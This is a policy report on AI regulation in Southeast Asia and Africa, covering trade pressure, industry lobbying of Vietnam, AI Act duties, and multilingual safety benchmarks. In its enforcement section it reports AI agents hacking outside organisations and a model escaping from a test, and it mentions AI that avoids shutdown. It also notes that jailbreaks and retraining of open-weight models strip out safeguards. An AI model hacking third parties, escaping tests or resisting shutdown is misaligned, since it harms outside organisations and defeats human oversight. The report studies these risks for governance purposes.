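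Washington has since turned to other trade laws, but a country's commitments in a trade agreement can still affect the duties on its goods before the agreement takes effect. In July 2026 Washington put a new 10% duty on Indonesian goods, rather than 12.5%, because Indonesia had committed in the agreement to ban imports made with forced labour.

Malaysia faces this pressure while it is negotiating tariffs with the United States. The talks will run into the first quarter of 2027. Malaysia wants to keep total American tariffs at or below 19%, while the United States has mentioned a range of 18–25%, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, plans to bring the AI bill to parliament in the same months. There is no evidence that the bill has come up in the talks, and Gobind has said that Malaysia keeps full autonomy over its decisions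 (The Sun Daily's *Digital trade deal with US does not affect sovereignty* (2025)).

#### Exporting American AI

The United States also wants these countries to buy American AI. A July 2025 executive order created a programme to export complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, with help from government lenders. It also directs officials to help partner countries create regulations that suit American AI and to identify foreign rules that hold back its sale.

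American officials have openly criticised European regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. A minister in Jakarta who proposes an EU-style law now risks diplomatic friction with the United States, a risk that did not exist when Vietnam's neighbours first discussed AI rules in 2023.

### What industry asked of Vietnam

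On 27 February 2026, two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked the Vietnamese government for an 18-month moratorium. CCIA (2026) argued that the government had not finished the implementing rules, that companies had little time to prepare, and that Vietnam still had to build up organisations able to assess AI systems. It also warned that uncertainty could keep companies out of the market, and pointed to delays in the EU and South Korea as precedents.

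The complaint about missing rules was fair. Dinh (2026), in *Vietnam AI law to take effect amid incomplete guidance, rushed rollout concerns*, reported the same day that Vietnam had not released all the implementing documents, and that companies had had little time to comment on the others. Local firms also feared that the high-risk criteria would delay products and burden small start-ups, according to Tech Policy Press' *Vietnam's new AI law balances innovation push with tight state control*.

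The law took effect on 1 March anyway. Its grace periods for existing systems were not a concession to CCIA, since Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (2026) shows that they were already in the law. The government is not known to have replied publicly.

Five American business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote to Vietnam's prime minister on 20 May, after the country issued Decree 142. Their letter, BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), made more detailed requests. Vietnam published its high-risk list about six weeks later, so the requests can be compared with the list.

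| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 18–24 months from March 2026 for new systems | Until 1 March 2027 for listed systems launched in the six months after 15 August 2026 |
| No high-risk label for software that only supports human decisions | At least 32 of the 46 entries apply only when no person approves, confirms or supervises |
| No numerical thresholds | The credit entry still depends on the size of the loan |
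| No automatic high-risk label for general-purpose AI | The list is based on specific uses |
| Use of international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 | Decree 142 already accepted documents that follow equivalent standards |

The groups got much of what they wanted, but their letter may not be the reason, since Vietnam may have planned some of these rules already. The letter confirms that individual ministries wrote thresholds into the draft list, which helps explain why the final list is so uneven.

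The groups also reminded the prime minister that Vietnam and the United States had agreed a framework for a trade deal in October 2025, and argued that burdensome AI rules would cause friction. AI rules can therefore become part of a trade negotiation even without an AI clause.

The same framework may also explain why Vietnam dropped its draft duties for general-purpose models and its revenue-based fines, which would have hurt large American companies most. Vietnam agreed to the framework between publishing the draft law and passing it. CCIA later thanked the government for consulting industry closely during the drafting. Trade pressure, lobbying and Vietnam's own doubts about enforcement would all have encouraged these changes, and the public record does not show how much each contributed.

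The request for ISO/IEC 42001 matters beyond Vietnam because large American companies would rather have one international certificate than a separate European one. In countries that adopt AI laws, they are likely to lobby against European technical standards even where they accept the law itself.

### China

China offers other governments technology and cooperation more than a law to copy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. In the non-binding plan, China promises developing countries help with infrastructure, skills and open-source models. China has no general AI law, only separate rules on subjects such as recommendation algorithms, generative AI and the labelling of synthetic content.

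Vietnam's drafters did not need to copy China or any other country to ban AI content that harms national security, because Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law already banned similar content.

China has more influence through its products. Huawei built many of Africa's mobile networks and sells cloud services in South Africa, Egypt, Thailand and Indonesia. Chinese companies also publish the strongest models that anyone can download and adapt. In 2025, AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen.

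Open Chinese models could make EU-style rules less attractive. Suppose a start-up in Nairobi turns one into a tool that scores loan applicants. Under a law like the AI Act, the start-up would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have to document how the system works, although the model's developer may have published little about the training data. Many Kenyan start-ups build on open models, so they have good reason to oppose such duties, regardless of the Chinese government's position.

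The American trade agreements could also affect which technology these countries use. Malaysia's agreement would require it to align with American export controls, which might limit its use of advanced Chinese chips. In a paper on ASEAN, as summarised by Legal Theory Blog, Liu warns that such alignments could separate two meanings of trustworthy AI, one based on how transparent and well supervised a system is and the other on which country it came from. A regulator that judged AI by its origin would have little reason to use the AI Act's tests.

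### The EU's agreements and its delay

The EU could use its own trade agreements to promote the AI Act, but it has not visibly done so. Its agreements with Singapore and Vietnam took effect in 2019 and 2020, before the Act existed. Its agreement with Kenya, in force since 2024, mainly covers goods. A digital trade agreement with Singapore, signed in May 2025, protects data flows and restricts demands for source code, much as the American agreements do. None of these EU agreements requires a partner to adopt the Act's rules.

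Indonesia wants to ratify its trade agreement with the EU by the end of December 2026, according to Antara News' *Indonesia aims to ratify IEU-CEPA by December to avoid tariff gap* (2026). Indonesia has also made no known commitment to align with the AI Act. Its senior economic minister said that changing US tariffs had sped up the deal, so American pressure appears to have helped Europe in this case (Antara News' *US tariffs accelerate Indonesia-EU trade deal, Airlangga says* (2026)).

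The EU may have done more to weaken its own example by postponing the high-risk rules. A government that wants to resist an EU-style law can now ask why it should impose duties that Europe found too early for its own companies. CCIA used this argument in Hanoi in February 2026, before the EU had adopted the postponement. It said the delay would be 18 months, though the final delay was 16 months for uses such as recruitment.

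There is little sign so far that the argument has worked. Vietnam kept its start date and Malaysia is still preparing its bill. Kenya's Senate committee opposed the country's bill in October, but Europe's delay was not among its reported reasons. The delay may still have influenced governments that never published a draft, but their reasons would be hard to find.

The delay could also help other countries. A parliament that waits until 2028 should be able to read most of the finished standards and see what compliance costs and which requirements companies misunderstood. It could then adopt only the parts that work.

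That benefit depends on how governments use the time. Kashyap argues that banks and hospitals should check the AI systems they buy without waiting for an AI law. A Bangkok hospital's contract could require the supplier to announce model updates, report incidents by a deadline, cooperate with inspectors and let the hospital suspend the system. The hospital could also ask for the supplier's test results and, if the product is a general-purpose model, use the documentation template from the EU's voluntary code. It would still need its own tests, because results on English text are a poor guide to how a model reads Thai medical notes.

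## What this means for global coverage of AI safety rules

How much of the world AI safety rules cover depends on what one counts:

- the share of people who live under a binding general AI law;
- the share of harmful uses of AI that such laws reach;
- the share of leading AI developers that at least one such law binds.

The three measures give very different answers for Southeast Asia and Africa.

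### Counting people, uses and developers

Vietnam, with about 102 million people, appears to be the only country in either region with a general AI law in force. Southeast Asia has more than 671 million people (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025, *SEA-SafeguardBench*), so Vietnam's law covers about 15% of the region's people. Africa has about 1.55 billion people and no general AI law known to be in force. Vietnam's law therefore covers just under 5% of the two regions' combined population.

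A few large countries could quickly change how many people AI laws cover. About a third of Africans live in the six countries that have an AI bill or are drafting one, and Nigeria alone has roughly 240 million people. Malaysia's bill would raise the share of Southeast Asians covered to only about 20%. Indonesia has more than 40% of the region's people, but its government has chosen presidential regulations over a general law.

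General AI laws also cover a small share of people worldwide. The EU, South Korea and Vietnam together have about 600 million people, roughly 7% of the world's population, and smaller countries with AI laws, such as Peru, add little. This excludes China's 1.4 billion people because China has no general AI law.

Even these figures overstate current coverage. Vietnam's law has applied since 1 March 2026, but high-risk systems already in use by then have at least 12 months to comply, and the EU's high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

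The second measure is harder to calculate because there is no agreed list of harmful uses. The EU's list of high-risk uses covers eight areas. Vietnam's list covers six of them, some only minimally. In Africa the share is zero, though some data protection laws there limit important decisions that software makes alone.

Coverage of developers is much higher. The EU's powers over general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Ten of the best-known developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba) have all made at least some models available to Europeans, so the AI Act probably applies to all of them.

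### Rules on use and rules on models

Suppose a bank in Lagos uses an American company's language model to help decide who gets a loan. The AI Act's duties on credit scoring don't apply, because the bank lends to Nigerians in Nigeria. If the software treats women unfairly, only a Nigerian authority can act. Rules on hiring and policing also protect people only where a local regulator enforces them.

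That regulator may find the American company hard to reach. Kashyap suggests holding the local bank or hospital responsible, because it chose the model and the regulator can contact it.

Rules on the model itself can work without a local regulator. If a developer trains its model to refuse to write phishing emails, the model should refuse in Lagos as well as in Lisbon. This is the most plausible way for the AI Act to protect people in countries that never copy it.

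### What the AI Act requires of the most powerful models

The Act puts its strictest model rules on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those with capabilities at or near the level of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model. It must also:

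- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level";
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where appropriate;
- protect the model and the computers that run it against theft and attack.

The words "at Union level" limit how far the Act protects people outside Europe. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the provider must deal with that risk because it threatens Europeans as well as Nigerians. The Act gives the provider much less reason to prevent messages that inflame an ethnic conflict in Nigeria, because they would threaten few Europeans.

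Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code, described on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is for the few whose models pose systemic risk, and it focuses on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation.

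| Developer | Signed the code? |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Yes |
| xAI | Safety and security chapter only |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not on the list of signatories |

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign the code. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do.

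#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model to test it, and order the provider to reduce risks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office prefers to start with technical discussions. As a last resort, the Office can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

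The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test, and Constantin reports that lawyers disagree about its reach (*'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). If the Act covers only models already on the market, it would do little for a Kenyan hospital attacked by an agent still in testing.

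*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. No fine or recall is known to have followed.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which three non-profits ask the EU to build the capacity to check what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. The AI Act may bind nearly all leading developers, but the Commission cannot yet verify much of what they do.

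### What reaches a user in Jakarta or Lagos

| Measure | Does it help outside the EU? |
|---|---|
| Safety training | Yes, because it is part of the model |
| Protection against theft of the model | Yes, since a thief could use the model against anyone |
| Filters that check requests and answers | Only if the company runs them everywhere |
| Incident reports | Not directly, because they go to EU authorities |
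| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Not necessarily, because the order covers the EU market |

Training a second model for Indonesia would cost far more than selling the European one there, so Indonesians normally get a model with the same safety training. But Indonesian regulators have no right to see the incident reports sent to the EU's AI Office. If a model sold in Indonesia helped criminals break into European banks, the AI Office would hear about it, but Indonesia's central bank might learn of it only from the news.

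The Act probably accounts for only part of this protection. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before its duties applied, and they would surely train their models to refuse some dangerous requests even without a law. The Act may mainly make it harder for them to cut back on safety work when competition gets tougher.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, weaken the protection that EU rules give people elsewhere. A start-up in Nairobi can retrain its copy until the model no longer refuses anything, and the developer can neither update that copy nor recall it. Many open-weight models are also too small to count as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act. A developer that avoids the EU altogether has no duties under the Act and can still sell its model in Lagos.

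### Safety in local languages

Safety training may also work less well in the languages people use in these regions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English. The Act doesn't require providers to test their models in Swahili or Javanese. But English, French and Portuguese are official EU languages, so many Africans who use AI in those languages should get much the same safeguards as Europeans.

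*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same safe and unsafe requests in English and ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba. Another AI model scored the safety of the models' responses from 0 to 100.

| Model | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (closed) | 98.8 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (closed) | 87.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 87.5 | 68.5 |
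| Qwen3.5 4B (open-weight) | 78.0 | 36.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open-weight) | 76.0 | 32.2 |

The gap is about 2 points for the best model and more than 40 for the two weakest. Azime and colleagues also found that models often failed to help with an unsafe request only because their answers made no sense. This apparent safety could disappear as soon as a model's Yoruba improves.

*LSR* (2026) found that models refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35–55% in four West African languages. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the small Llama model gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but gave 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Tagalog.

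The strongest models seem to have nearly closed the safety gap between languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026, in languages that included Swahili, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese. For the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, safety differed by less than one percentage point between the less-resourced languages and the others. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) likewise found no difference between English and a set of four languages for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, while most other models did slightly worse on the full set.

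These results are compatible, because the large gaps come mostly from small open-weight models. These models are the least covered by the Act's systemic-risk duties and the easiest for a start-up in Nairobi to afford. Someone in Jakarta probably gets something close to European safeguards from a leading chatbot but may not from a local app.

Filters that flag harmful text have a similar weakness. Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models as filters in seven Southeast Asian languages and in English. On average, the models scored 5 to 6 points lower out of 100 in the regional languages than in English, and they did worst in Tamil and Burmese.

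#### The joint tests

Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, have run joint exercises on the same question. Singapore and Kenya took part in two of them, along with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

The first, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay and Kiswahili (Swahili). The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. People who knew the languages checked the answers. The models were usually slightly less safe outside English, but every language stayed within about 10–15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks. In Kiswahili the two models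 differed by up to 31 percentage points, so the choice of model could matter more than the language.

In the second exercise, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that use tools to carry out tasks. The agents faced fraud and attempts to get them to leak private information, in nine languages including Kiswahili. The larger model passed about 46% of the tests on average and the smaller one about 23%. These rates were lower than in the chat exercise, although an agent could also fail by doing a harmless task badly. The agents did slightly better in English overall, but there was no consistent pattern by language.

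### Safety institutes in Singapore and Kenya

Countries that can run such tests themselves, such as Singapore, depend less on the AI Office. Singapore led the first exercise and the fraud and privacy part of the second, and ran the main tests. It also brought together more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in models' answers in regional languages, and they found over 1,000.

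Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network. In the second exercise it wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, translated material into Kiswahili and helped analyse the cybersecurity results. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no record of Kenya running the models in any of the exercises. They caution that this doesn't prove Kenya was unable to.

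A study of twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa from 2022 to 2025 found that evaluators were at most partly independent where Africans designed the tests but outsiders controlled the computers, money or access to the models. If Kenya's institute relied on free credits from an AI company to test that company's model in Kiswahili, the company could withdraw them before the next version came out. Inviting Kenya to more joint tests won't solve this unless Kenya can also choose what to test and repeat the test later.

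New laws in the two regions don't fill the gap either. Vietnam's law and Kenya's bill have no duties for general-purpose models, however powerful. Malaysia's planned bill comes closest, since the country's minister has said the bill will deal with AI that avoids being shut down.

A small country would struggle to make a leading developer submit its model for testing, because the developer could stop selling there. The country could much more easily ask for a copy of the incident reports that the developer already sends to the EU. This would be little extra work for the developer, and the country's regulator would learn of problems without needing its own laboratory.

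### Whether weak rules attract risky products

A common worry is that strict rules in Europe push dangerous products towards countries with weak ones. In most classrooms, the EU bans cameras that read pupils' emotions, but a company that makes them can look for customers in countries without such a ban. The Act doesn't stop European companies from exporting systems they are banned from selling at home. Another version of this worry is that governments deliberately keep their rules weak to attract investment.

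Other products that would break European rules at home have been sold or approved for export elsewhere. The Swiss campaign group Public Eye and Greenpeace's investigative unit found that in 2018 EU countries approved the export of more than 81,000 tonnes of pesticides containing chemicals banned on their own fields. In 2016 Public Eye reported that diesel on sale in Africa contained up to 378 times as much sulphur as Europe allowed.

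There is little evidence that companies avoid EU rules by taking AI products to countries with weaker ones. Worldcoin's iris scans broke Kenya's data protection act, but the company also scanned people in Spain and Germany, so it wasn't avoiding European law. The features that Google and Apple held back from the EU launched first in the United States, and the known disputes over them were mostly about competition and privacy.

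Leading developers seem unlikely to move to a regulatory haven. In a 2017 review of research on environmental rules, Dechezleprêtre and Sato found that strict rules had small effects on where companies invest and trade compared with other factors. Developers of advanced models need enormous computing power and scarce engineers, which few countries in either region can offer. A developer that moved to Lagos would still have to follow the AI Act to serve European customers. Light rules can also attract useful products.

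The risk is greater with small companies that sell a single harmful product and don't need the European market. An importing country can deal with some of these products without copying the whole AI Act. In 2017 Ghana cut its limit for sulphur in imported diesel from 3,000 to 50 parts per million. It didn't need the rest of European fuel law to do this, but it did need people to test the fuel. A ban on emotion-reading cameras in schools would be easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to find out what the school bought. Live facial recognition for the police is the hardest case, because the government would have to ban a product it buys itself.
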